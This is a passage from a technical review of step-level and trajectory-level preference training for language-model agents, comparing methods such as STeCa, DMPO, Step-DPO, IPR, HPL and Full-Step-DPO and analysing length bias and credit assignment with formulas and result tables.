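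A mask only stops training from reinforcing the mistake, so the agent may keep making it as often as before. A developer could apply similar masks in DPO by leaving mistakes out of the chosen run's log-probability sum and sound repairs out of the rejected run's. These three projects used masks in imitation learning, so their results don't show how well masks would work with preference pairs.

### Revised and spliced runs

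Another approach is to build a recovery from a failed run. In *Agent-R*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) use tree search to try different actions from the same point in a task. They label each run good or bad by whether its final reward passes a threshold, as the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes. The agent then looks for the first error it can recognize in a bad run. The researchers cut the run there, attach a good branch that starts from the same point in the tree, and train the agent on the result by imitation. They report a 5.59% improvement over the baselines across three environments.

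Splicing can create a history that couldn't have happened. The good branch starts from before the mistake, so its observations don't reflect the mistake's effects. This hardly matters if the mistake was a wasted search, but if the agent had deleted a file, the good branch would still show the file.

Lan and colleagues avoid this by running their agent from real, evenly spaced states in an expert's failed runs. If the agent succeeds from one point but fails from the next, they infer that the expert did something harmful in between. They look for a successful continuation from the later point and train the agent to imitate it. In WebShop, the agent succeeded on 62% of tasks, compared with 53.6% for an agent trained to imitate only successful runs. They try each point only once per round, which makes the test noisy. An agent with a steady 70% chance of success would pass at one point and fail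 at the next 21% of the time, even if the expert had done nothing wrong.

Other methods replace the mistake, which teaches the agent to avoid it but gives no practice in recovering from it. In Yang and colleagues' method for mathematics, a model compares its failed solution with a reference solution, finds the first error and writes one corrected step. They tested this on 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The model succeeded 1.56% of the time when it continued from the corrected step, compared with 0.07% when it continued from the mistake or restarted just before it without a correction. They then trained the model to imitate the steps before the error and the corrected step, before applying reinforcement learning.

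Shi and colleagues also apply their review-and-retry method to successful runs that the agent judges inefficient. They train with reinforcement learning, and the reward still determines how much credit each run gets. If the original and the retry both earn the highest reward in their group, both endings get the same positive weight. The agent then gets a better example, but training doesn't favor it over the wasteful one.

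*STeCa* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct comparison of imitation and preference training. It estimates the chance of success after each step from five rollouts, and flags the agent's step as a mistake if the estimate is lower than after the expert's previous step. GPT-4o then replaces the mistake with the expert's action and a written reflection, and the rest of the expert's run follows. The table shows average success in ALFWorld and VirtualHome, another simulation of household tasks, for agents based on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

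| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert runs | 63.3% |
| ETO (whole-run preference pairs) | 66.9% |
| IPR (whole-run and step-level pairs) | 68.6% |
| Imitation with STeCa's data | 69.6% |
| Imitation and DPO with STeCa's data | 70.0% |
| Reward-weighted training with STeCa's data | 70.9% |

Changing the data made a larger difference than changing the loss. Imitation with the revised runs scored 6.3 points higher than imitation of expert runs, and DPO added only 0.4 points. On unseen VirtualHome tasks that started with mistakes already in the history, the full method scored 14.8% higher than IPR in relative terms.

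Part of the gain came from using GPT-4o to write the reflections. When the agent wrote them itself, average success for the full method fell from 70.9% to 68.0%. Five rollouts are too few to detect reversible mistakes reliably. If the chance of success is 70%, Wang and colleagues' rule flags a harmless step 36% of the time and a mistake that lowers the chance to 68% only 39% of the time.

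## How the pairs push trajectory length up or down

Preference training can make the agent stop sooner or keep working longer, depending on which runs succeed. A detour that the agent later corrects may not change the outcome, but it makes the run longer. Length affects training because the log-probability of a run is a sum over every token the agent wrote.

### A 5-step run paired with a 20-step run

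Suppose an agent writes 100 tokens per step, and a developer pairs a successful 5-step run with a failed 20-step run. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the first update weights each token's log-probability gradient by +0.05 in the successful run and −0.05 in the failed one. The failed run supplies 80% of the terms in the gradient because it has 2,000 tokens and the successful run has 500.

The long run also makes the pair lose influence sooner, after a smaller change to the step that caused the failure. If training moves each token's log-probability by 0.01 in the intended direction, the successful run gains 5 and the failed run loses 20. The gap is then 25, and the shared weight falls from 0.05 to about 0.008. With two 5-step runs, the same change per token gives a gap of 10 and a weight of about 0.027.

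Training can shorten or lengthen later runs, depending on the steps that end a run, such as buying a product or submitting an answer. If the failed run kept searching until it hit the step limit, 15 searches after the successful run had finished, training lowers the probability of every search in the failed run, including those 15, and so makes stopping more likely at those points. If the failed run guessed after 5 steps and the successful one searched for 20, training makes an early answer less likely and further searching more likely.

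A push toward longer or shorter trajectories can be correct. When pairs are drawn at random from an agent's own successes and failures, the expected first update favors stopping only where stopping succeeds more often than the agent's average action. The push becomes a bias when something other than success determines whether longer runs are preferred or rejected. The tie-break in *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent* directly rewards extra searches. *MiroThinker* filters out runs that give no answer, which removes failures at the step limit and the push toward stopping that they would have added.

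### Measured lengths of successful and failed runs

When researchers pool runs from many tasks, failed runs are usually longer than successful ones. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, found this for all three coding agents they studied. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found it for all 19 coding agents they studied, with failed runs 14% to 112% longer. But agents fail more often on hard tasks, and hard tasks take more steps whatever the outcome. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task, the successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks. The table shows average step counts on SWE-bench Verified.

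| Comparison | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, all tasks | 54.1 | 98.6 |
| SWE-agent, all tasks | 152.0 | 180.1 |
| Prometheus, all tasks | 146.6 | 220.9 |
| 19 agents, matched by task | 44.0 | 39.6 |

The first three rows come from Majgaonkar and colleagues, who count each thought, action and result as a separate step, so only the direction of the difference can be compared with the last row.

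The last row compares runs on the same task, as preference pairs do, but each run comes from a different agent, and stronger agents may both work longer and succeed more often. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a closer match to an agent's own pairs in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*. They ran each of eight models four times per coding problem and ranked the four runs by token cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then leveled off, while agents viewed and edited the same files more often in the costlier runs. Pairs from such runs would push slightly against the shortest ones and otherwise have little effect on length. Token cost includes text that the model rereads at each step, so it is only a rough guide to how much the agent wrote.

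Research agents fail much more often on long runs than on short ones. *SearchSwarm* (2026) tested its agent on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. Correct runs most often took 3 to 5 turns by the main agent, while incorrect runs varied widely in length, with a second peak around 20 to 30 turns. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a DeepSeek agent succeeded in 279 of the 287 runs that ended within 20 actions, but in only 24 of the 170 that took 61 to 100. Neither paper compares long and short runs on the same questions, so harder questions probably explain much of the difference.

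Failures can also be short. On the scientific coding tasks of *ScienceIDE* (2026), a Qwen agent exhausted its budget in 37.3% of attempts, and its failures averaged 48.5 minutes. A Haiku agent never timed out, and its failures averaged 7.7 minutes. Pairs from the same benchmark could therefore push the Qwen agent toward shorter trajectories and the Haiku agent toward longer ones. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) found both patterns in one agent. Its pass rate fell as it made more tool calls, but its shortest runs also did badly because many had stalled before doing any real work.

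Step-limit failures may be a minority even in long tasks. The coding agent in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) averaged 61.2 steps and failed in 32% of its runs, but only 8% of its runs hit the step limit, so at most a quarter of its failures were step-limit failures.

### Length penalties and per-token averages

The first corrections came from work on chat. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how strongly DPO can amplify a small difference. Preferred answers in their dialogue data averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, yet the trained model's answers were about twice as long. They subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward, which changes the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss from $m$ to

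$$m + \alpha\,(|e_w| - |e_l|)$$

where $|e|$ is the number of tokens in a run. The added term is fixed for each pair, so it changes the pair's weight but not the relative weights of the steps. Pairs with a shorter chosen side count more. The penalty brought answer lengths close to those of the SFT model, without a statistically significant change in quality.

A penalty tuned for chat can be far too strong for agents. At $\alpha = 0.01$, which Park and colleagues used for dialogue, a difference of 1,500 tokens shifts $m$ by 15. If the 5-step run is chosen, the pair's starting weight doubles to 0.1. If the 20-step run is chosen, the weight falls almost to zero, so nearly every pair in which success took a much longer search would add almost nothing to training. Where failures already reach the step limit, the pairs already push toward shorter runs, and the penalty adds to that push.

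Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, instead divide the log-probability by the length and drop the reference policy. The reward becomes

$$r(u,e) = \frac{\beta}{|e|}\log \pi_\theta(e\mid u),$$

and the loss also asks the chosen side to win by a fixed margin. Without the division, their models wrote longer but worse answers. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, keeps the reference policy and averages the log-ratio per token, on the grounds that a summed gap partly reflects length.

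The evidence for averaging is mixed even in chat. Meng and colleagues found that it clearly helped DPO only where the data had a strong length bias. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), adding averaging to another DPO variant significantly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks.

For agents, averaging also changes the reward behind the first update. If the pairs come from the agent's own runs and the loss keeps the reference policy, the expected update follows the policy gradient for a reward of $(R-p)/|e|$ instead of $R-p$. For example, if $p$ is 0.5 and length is counted in steps, a success gets a reward of 0.1 when it takes 5 steps and 0.025 when it takes 20, while a failure gets $-0.1$ or $-0.025$. Training therefore favors successes that are fast and failures that are slow. When success is unlikely, an agent gets a higher expected reward by running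 to the step limit than by stopping early.

Averaging log-probabilities can also favor a less reliable method. Suppose the overall success rate is 60%, a 5-step method succeeds 75% of the time, and a 20-step method with more checks succeeds 90% of the time. Summing log-probabilities gives the longer method twice the weight of the shorter one (0.30 against 0.15), while averaging them gives it half the weight (0.015 against 0.03).

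### DMPO's step discounting

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduces DMPO, a loss designed for runs of unequal length. DMPO limits changes in how often the agent reaches each combination of state and action, whereas DPO limits how far the policy drifts from the reference policy. In DMPO's derivation, each step adds a $\log Z$ term, so the terms don't cancel when one run has 5 steps and the other has 20. DMPO therefore discounts later steps by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and divides each run's sum by the total of its discounts, which leaves one $\log Z$ term per run, and these two cancel.

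In the final loss, step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps has the weight

$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T},$$

counting from $t = 0$. The first step always has a weight of 1, and later steps have less. The table applies the different losses to the example, leaving out factors that all steps of a pair share.

| Loss | All of the 5-step run | All of the 20-step run | Last step of the 20-step run |
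|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, with or without a length penalty | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Per-token average | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| DMPO, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 3.0 | 10.2 | 0.05 |
| DMPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.000001 |

When $\gamma$ is close to 1, DMPO still gives the longer run more than three times the total weight of the shorter one. A $\gamma$ of 0.5 nearly equalizes the totals, but only because steps after the first few get almost no weight. Training then barely penalizes a decisive mistake made late in the failed run, and it penalizes the opening steps most, even though they are often correct.

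Both kinds of normalization also keep shared opening steps from fully canceling, as they do in plain DPO. Suppose a 5-step run and a 20-step run begin with the same two steps. Under per-token averaging, each shared step gets a net weight of +0.15 if the 5-step run is chosen and −0.15 if the 20-step run is chosen. Under DMPO with $\gamma = 0.99$, the first step cancels, but the second gets a net weight of about −0.15 if the 5-step run is chosen.

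Shi and colleagues tested DMPO with expert runs as the chosen side and failures full of repeated actions or meaningless words as the rejected side. It beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by at most 0.025 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. When they grouped the pairs by the length of the rejected run, DPO's score in ScienceWorld fell quickly as length increased, but DMPO's did not. Longer rejected runs probably also contained more repetition, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of noise. After they removed the noisy runs, DMPO scored 0.701 to ETO's 0.698 in WebShop, and 0.724 to 0.685 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks.

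These tests used 7-billion-parameter models in 2024. Discounting later steps is still in use, for example in *LiteCoder-Terminal*, but a fixed schedule discounts a necessary final check as much as a useless search at the same step.

### TIPO and pairs of unequal length

*Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test on agents that operate phone apps. Both runs in each pair complete the task, and the chosen one better matches the user's attitude to privacy. A privacy-conscious run often has extra steps, such as refusing a permission or logging out.

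The TIPO method inserts "no action" placeholders until both runs have the same number of steps, then compares them position by position. It gives more weight to steps that matter for privacy and ignores any position where the chosen run has a placeholder. Extra steps in a rejected run therefore get no penalty, while extra steps in a chosen run still become more likely. This removes a pressure toward shorter runs but keeps the pressure toward longer ones, which suits a user who wants extra precautions but would not discourage an agent from looping until the step limit.

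On a score for following the user's privacy preference, DPO reached 31.9, SimPO 35.9 and TIPO 46.2. Ignoring the placeholders alone gave 35.5, and weighting the privacy steps alone gave 38.9, so handling unequal length helped, but identifying the important steps helped more. Agreement with the reference steps stayed between 64% and 66% for all these methods. The labels record privacy preferences, so the result may not apply to pairs that compare success with failure.

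### Better decisions or skipped checks

In *TGPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured run length directly in web agents. Their method, Tree-Guided Preference Optimization (TGPO), merges runs into a tree and trains on preferences between single actions. The table gives average steps on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real websites. The last column is the total minus the redundant steps.

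| Training | All steps | Redundant steps | Other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.79 | 3.31 | 9.48 |
| SFT | 11.73 | 2.76 | 8.97 |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.53 | 2.88 | 8.65 |
| SFT, then TGPO | 10.71 | 2.52 | 8.19 |

Most of the drop in steps from the base model to DPO came from the SFT stage. DPO removed only 0.20 steps, and redundant steps rose slightly. On a second set of shopping tasks, DPO made runs a little longer, from 9.73 steps to 9.85. This DPO baseline used step labels from the tree, so these figures don't measure the effect of whole-run pairs.

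TGPO is meant to shorten runs, since its reward favors short paths and penalizes returning to an earlier state. Applied after SFT, it cut the average run by 1.02 steps, but only 0.24 of those were redundant by the paper's measure. The other 0.78 could reflect more direct routes or fewer useful checks. If the averages include failed runs, they could also have fallen because the agent failed less often.

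A fairer test would compare run lengths only on tasks that the agent solves both before and after training, and record which kinds of steps disappear. Successful runs often contain many steps that could be removed safely. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) found a deviation or loop in 51% of 1,294 successful runs. Losing verification steps would be more worrying. Among the 19 coding agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, those that spent a larger share of their steps on validation tended to solve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.50. One exception solved 78% of tasks with almost no validation.

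*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) offers a way to look for missing steps. For each task, Lee lists the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families, then measures how closely a run's tools match that list. In 488 cases where the same model both succeeded and failed at a task, the successful runs matched better by 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was still 0.053 after adjusting for run length, so the choice of tools matters largely independently of length. If runs become shorter after training, a developer could check whether they dropped tools on the list or tools outside it.

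The most direct way to measure the value of a skipped check, such as rereading an edited file or running the tests, is to return to the point where the shortened run ended, add the check, and see whether the agent succeeds more often. This would miss the value of required checks that don't affect the grade, so the developer would have to count those separately.

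## Comparing single steps and segments instead of whole trajectories

Returning to an earlier point in a run can also supply training data. If two continuations start from the same history and one does better, the shared steps can't explain the difference, so the loss can leave them out.

Write $h$ for the shared history, and $x_w$ and $x_l$ for the better and worse continuations. For any text $x$ that the agent writes after $h$, let

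$$d(x\mid h) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid h)}$$

be the amount by which training has raised its log-probability. Step-level DPO then minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(x_w\mid h) - d(x_l\mid h)\,]\big),$$

which is the ordinary DPO loss with the shared history in place of the task. Methods differ in how much of the continuation $x$ covers, who wrote $h$, and how they decide which side is better.

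In the earlier sales task, the agent has listed the files and printed the first rows of the sales file. One continuation keeps the June rows, adds up the amounts and reports the total, while the other does the same with the May rows. The table shows which steps the first update makes more or less likely. For methods that need two finished runs, the failed run loaded the whole file instead of printing its first rows.

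| What the loss compares | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Whole runs | Print, June, add, report | Load, May, add, report |
| One step | June | May |
| Everything after the decision | June, add, report | May, add, report |
| A two-step segment | June, add | May, add |
| Every step, weighted by a score | All steps of the successful run, by unequal amounts | All steps of the failed run, by unequal amounts |
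| Matched states in two finished runs | Print, June, add, report, each in its own comparison | Load, May, add, report, each in its own comparison |

If the agent writes both continuations and the developer pairs successes with failures at random, the earlier result for whole runs still holds, with the state value $V(h)$ replacing the overall success rate $p$. The first step after $h$ gets a weight proportional to its advantage, and the steps before $h$ get none, so they no longer add noise. *GPO* (2025), which trains models on critical steps in their reasoning, proves a related result about the end of training. If the reference policy supplies the histories and both candidate steps, and the preferences follow the steps' advantages, the best policy multiplies each step's reference probability by $\exp(A/\beta)$ and rescales. Many practical methods break these conditions by taking the history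 or the chosen side from an expert.

### One step against another

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) developed single-step pairs for mathematics, where a failed solution often starts correctly. When a model's solution ends in a wrong answer, a person or GPT-4 checks the steps in order until the first error. The model then writes several new continuations from the correct steps before that error, and the researchers keep those that reach the right answer. The first step of a kept continuation becomes the chosen step, and the erroneous step becomes the rejected one. A continuation can reach the right answer through a faulty step, so the chosen steps may need checking too.

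In the sales task, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(\text{June}\mid h)-d(\text{May}\mid h)\,]\big).$$

This removes the penalty on correct steps before and after the mistake. The same model generated the history and both candidates, so the pair doesn't reward an expert's habits. Lai and colleagues avoid corrections written by people or GPT-4 because the model assigns such text much lower probability, which makes it harder to learn from.

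One of their pairs shows that the credit assignment problem can remain within a single step. The problem asks for the smallest positive $x$ for which $x + 4609$ leaves a remainder of 2104 when divided by 12. Three correct steps lead to −2505. The rejected step then adds 12 × 210 and gets 30, while the chosen step divides by 12 and gets 3. Adding multiples of 12 is a valid method, and the correct sum, 15, would also have led to 3. The only mistake is in the arithmetic, but training lowers the probability of the whole step, including the valid method. The same problem can arise in an agent's step, which can contain several paragraphs of reasoning before a short command.

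Agent tasks also differ from math problems in two ways. First, a partial math solution is only text, so a model can try a different next step directly, whereas the developer must restore an agent's environment to the same state before the agent can try one. Second, an agent can undo a mistake, so the first error in a failed run may not have caused the failure. For example, an agent may fix a wrong filter but later fail because it miscopied a total. A method that always targets the first error would train on the filter instead of the miscopied total.

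The data is also fragmented, since each failed run yields a comparison at only one decision.

### Expert actions against the agent's own

In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) build single-step pairs for agents without running the environment. At each step of an expert run, they sample four candidate actions from the current agent. They discard candidates that a program can't parse or that amount to the expert's action, such as the same tool call with its arguments in a different order. The most probable remaining candidate becomes the rejected action, and the expert's action becomes the chosen one. If no candidate remains, they skip the step until the next round of sampling.

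At the filter step, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}}\,[\,d(\text{June}\mid h)-d(\text{May}\mid h)\,]\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the longer action. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ keeps long actions from dominating short ones.

The method rejects the agent's candidate action without executing it to check whether it works. One step earlier, the expert printed the first rows of the file. If the agent would have loaded the whole file instead, loading becomes the rejected action, even though it works equally well. Single-step pairs were meant to stop training from penalizing correct steps, but this method still penalizes them whenever the agent's correct step differs from the expert's.

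Chen and Yuille's analysis of the first update supports the same conclusion. If the rejected action is sampled at random from the reference policy, the preference loss initially pushes in exactly the same direction as imitation, toward the expert's choices and away from the agent's. With an added SFT term of weight $\lambda$, the size of the combined push is proportional to $\lambda + \beta/2$. They use $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.008$, so the preference term supplies less than 1% of that push, even before the division by $\sqrt{n}$. The preference term's share can grow in later updates, and rejecting the most probable candidate instead of a random one focuses the term on the agent's most likely departures from the expert.

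The method handles formatting carefully. Two tool calls can differ in layout as well as in the decision they express, so DPO could learn to prefer a layout rather than a decision. To prevent this, Chen and Yuille write both actions in the same randomly chosen format and sometimes rename the tools. They also insert an earlier mistake and its correction into some histories, which gives the agent a little practice in states that follow a recovery.

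When pairs are built only along expert runs, training covers only states that the expert reached. Suppose an agent leaves the expert's path with a probability of 5% at each step. Only 36% of its 20-step runs stay on that path to the end, and the others spend their remaining steps in states with no training pairs. Chen and Yuille acknowledge this limit and recommend the method for tasks where expert runs cover the important decisions. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of language models, also describes pairs built at selected decision points after histories that the current model didn't write. Some of these pairs teach the model to call a search tool before answering. The developers use this stage as a warm start for reinforcement learning, which can then train the model on states that it reaches itself.

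*RRO* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the history from the agent's own run instead. It samples next actions one at a time and uses rollouts to estimate the chance of success after each. It stops sampling once an estimate is at least as high as the one for the previous step, then pairs the best action sampled with the worst.

In the sales task, the estimate before the filter is about 0.6. If the agent first picks May, the estimate falls to zero and sampling continues until it picks June, which gives a useful pair. If it picks June first, sampling stops with one action and nothing to compare it with. This does little harm, but the same stopping rule is a problem after a mistake. If every rollout from the May filter fails, the estimate there is zero, and the estimate after any next action is at least as high. Sampling therefore stops at the first action, so the method produces no pair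 that would teach the agent to go back and fix the filter.

### Everything after the decision

IPR forms longer comparisons. Xiong and colleagues let the agent take over from each point in an expert's run and finish the task. They keep a pair if the agent's first action has a lower estimated value than the expert's, by more than a set threshold, and the agent's run also ends with a lower reward. The loss then compares everything that follows:

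$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(\text{June, add, report}\mid h)-d(\text{May, add, report}\mid h)\,]\big).$$

The loss that Xiong and colleagues call step-level gives the addition and the report the same weight as the filter, as a whole-run loss would. The estimated values determine only whether the pair enters the dataset. In WebShop, where the threshold is 0.01, an action that lowers the expected reward by 0.02 can produce a pair with the same initial weight as one that lowers it by 0.8.

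How much this improves on whole-run pairs depends on where the two continuations split. In a 20-step expert run, a split at the last step leaves one step on the chosen side, while a split at the first step leaves all 20. If the splits are spread evenly, the chosen side averages 10.5 steps, so the method only about halves the number of chosen steps that share the credit.

Because an expert wrote the chosen continuation, the expert's habits after the decision still get positive weights. The shared history also comes from the expert, so no chosen continuation starts from one of the agent's own mistakes. Those mistakes appear only in rejected continuations, so training can discourage them but provides no examples of recovering from them.

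*Skill or Skip?* (2026) creates two branches from one point in a run, forcing the agent to use a particular skill in one and to skip it in the other. A rule based on outcome and efficiency ranks the branches, but a mask limits the loss to the agent's first $n$ turns after the split. Setting $n$ to 1 gives a single-step comparison, and a large $n$ gives a comparison like IPR's. The developer has to choose one cutoff for decisions that may take one turn or ten to play out. The method also trains on pairs of whole runs, with the same loss.

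### Segments of several steps

A single step can be too small a unit to compare. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fetching an apple from a fridge, which requires the agent to walk to the fridge, open it and take the apple. Suppose the current agent takes the apple only 10% of the time after opening the fridge. Opening the fridge then has a value of only 0.1, and five rollouts from that point will all fail 59% of the time. The step looks useless because the agent usually fails to take the apple next. A segment that includes both actions shows the benefit of opening the fridge.

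Gao and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), divides expert runs into such segments, which they call action groups. They tried four ways of dividing a run:

- into three groups of equal length
- into groups of three steps each
- at points where the agent's next action is unusually uncertain
- by asking GPT-4o to identify the subtasks

From the start of each expert group, the agent writes its own group with the same number of steps. If GPT-4o puts the filter and the addition into one group, the loss in the sales task is

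$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(\text{June, add}\mid h)-d(\text{May, add}\mid h)\,]\big).$$

The report step no longer shares the credit or blame, but the addition still does. HPL also combines this loss with an imitation loss, the whole-run loss and IPR's loss, so the agent is still trained on the undivided credit that those losses assign.

Giving both groups the same number of steps keeps length from deciding the comparison, but it can cut off a sound approach that takes longer. After two steps, an agent that checks the column names before filtering for June has the right rows but not yet the sum. The agent is still on course to succeed, but the expert's group is always the chosen one.

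HPL sorts the pairs into nine categories by group length and by the gap in estimated value between the two sides. Training starts with short groups and large gaps, then adds short groups with medium gaps and medium-length groups with large gaps, and finally uses all nine categories. The boundaries between large, medium and small gaps are 0.7 and 0.4. Each value is estimated from five rollouts, so when both true values are near 0.5, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.32. That is slightly more than the width of the middle category, so chance will often put a pair in the wrong category.

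Gao and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for segments. For runs of $T$ steps, they state that a group length $k$ proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$ adds at most $\epsilon$ of bias and reduces the variance of the loss by a factor of roughly $T/\log(1/\epsilon)$, compared with either whole-run or step-level DPO. The proof has several problems when applied to these agents.

It assumes that rewards lose value with delay, by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so that whatever happens after the group matters little. The required group length is

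$$k = \left\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{2\beta R_{\max}} \right\rceil,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, a maximum reward of 1 and the paper's $\beta$ of 0.3, the formula gives 637 steps. Runs in ALFWorld stop after 30. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.5 brings the group length down to four, but a reward ten steps away then counts for a thousandth of its value. The three benchmarks in the paper give their only reward at the end, and Gao and colleagues themselves describe them as having $\gamma$ close to 1.

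The proof also compares only the rewards collected inside each group and omits the value of the position the group leads to. In these benchmarks, every group except the last collects no reward. HPL uses rollouts to estimate the value that the proof omits, so the proof describes a different comparison from the one HPL makes.

The proof of the variance claim treats groups from one run as independent because they don't overlap, but they share a task and the later ones follow from the earlier ones. Also, for $N$ runs, the proof's bound on the variance of step-level DPO shrinks in proportion to $1/(NT)$, while its formula for groups gives $k/(NT)$, so groups gain no extra factor of $T$ over single steps. Segments may still work better, as the apple example suggests, but experiments would have to show this.

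### Weighting every step by a score

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO ignores the useful information in all the other steps. They also see it as a way of selecting data rather than a new loss, since it applies ordinary DPO to shorter texts. Their method, again for mathematics, keeps both whole solutions but gives each step its own weight. The update direction for a pair becomes

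$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_i \alpha^w_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^w_i\mid h^w_i)-\sum_i \alpha^l_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^l_i\mid h^l_i)\right].$$

The weights come from a score $r_i$ for each step, with a constant $\kappa$ that controls how strongly the scores matter:

$$\alpha^w_i = \frac{e^{\kappa r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa r_j}},\qquad \alpha^l_i = \frac{e^{-\kappa r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\kappa r_j}}.$$

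High-scoring steps get most of the credit in a successful run, and low-scoring steps get most of the blame in a failed one.

The scores come from a process reward model (PRM), which rates individual steps. To train it, Xu and colleagues sample 32 solutions per problem and label every step with its solution's final result. A harmless step appears in both right and wrong solutions, so it gets both labels, even though each label is assigned by outcome as in the original flaw. A well-trained PRM will therefore predict the chance of success after each step, $Q$, though a finite dataset gives only a noisy estimate.

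The weights depend on how good the agent's position is, not on how much the step changed it. Suppose a perfect scorer rates the five steps of the failed sales run at 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 and 0. With $\kappa = 5$, listing the files and loading the sales file each get about 2% of the penalty, while the May filter gets 32%. The addition and the report also get 32% each, although they are correct given the rows they use, so the method penalizes correct steps after the mistake as heavily as the mistake itself. Weights based on the drop in score from one step to the next would single out the filter.

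The weights are also always positive, so every step in a failed run gets some penalty, including a successful repair. They add up to 1 within each run, which stops a long run from outweighing a short one. This also keeps shared opening steps from fully canceling. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, each step's weight approaches one divided by the number of steps in its run. This matches plain DPO, up to a constant factor, only if the two runs are equally long, although Xu and colleagues state that the method becomes plain DPO in this limit.

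### Matching states across finished runs

All the methods that sample a new continuation from a shared history need a way to return to it, or at least an expert run to follow. Truong and colleagues avoid both by looking for similar states in two finished runs. They sample four runs per question and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. For each state in the better run, a program finds the most similar state in the worse one, without ever moving backward. If it matches the two sales runs step by step, the loss is

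$$-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(a^w_i\mid h^w_i)-d(a^l_i\mid h^l_i)\,]\big),$$

and its third term compares the June filter with the May filter.

Splitting the pair this way fixes one fault of trajectory-level DPO, in which all steps share a single weight that shrinks for all of them at once. Each comparison now has its own weight, so the model keeps getting updates on the filter until it has learned to tell June from May.

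But the labels still come from the outcome of the whole run. The step from the better run is always labeled as preferred, so training makes printing the first rows more likely relative to loading the file. The two additions are also paired, so training raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other. Because the two additions follow different histories, the normalizing term in DPO's derivation doesn't cancel.

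The similarity measure adds one point if the two steps take the same action, one point if they use the same tool, and up to one point for overlap between the agent's notes. The program therefore favors matches in which both runs did the same thing, even though training would benefit most from comparing different actions in similar situations.

Truong and colleagues also multiply each comparison's loss by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the preferred side. The factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0025 at $p = 0.95$, so training focuses on comparisons that the model hasn't learned. Some of these are rare and important decisions, but others are hard to learn because the two actions are equally good, and the factor keeps their weight relatively high too.

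Scoring whole runs also introduces a preference for shorter runs with fewer tool calls. Truong and colleagues subtract up to 0.05 from a run's score for tool calls and up to 0.05 for length. If all four runs succeed, these penalties alone decide which run wins, and every matched step in the winning run can count as better.

*What Broke &amp; Why* uses a stricter match for web agents. It pairs two actions only if both attempts reached the same page with the same goal. A program checks the match by comparing the page's address and a fingerprint of its contents. A separate checker judges each action, so the label doesn't come from the final result. In one pair, the preferred action sets a ticket's priority to "High" and the rejected action sets it to "Low", because the goal specified high priority. A checker like this can also flag a broken rule that doesn't affect the outcome.

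Such exact matches are probably rare when pages change often or the agent works mostly in free text. Even an exact match covers only what is on the page. Two customer-service runs can reach the same refund form when only one has verified the customer's identity, so the right next action differs.

### Reading step rewards from whole-run pairs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, keep the whole-run pairs but don't train the agent on them directly. Their method, iStar, first posted as OPRL, uses the pairs to train a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, and reads a reward for each step from it:

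$$r(h_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent as it stood before the current update. A step gets a positive reward if training on the pairs has made it more likely under the second model than it was under the agent. This puts to use the idea that a DPO model contains an implicit value function. It needs no expert histories, no return to earlier states and no labels for individual steps.

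For the two sales runs, the second model minimizes

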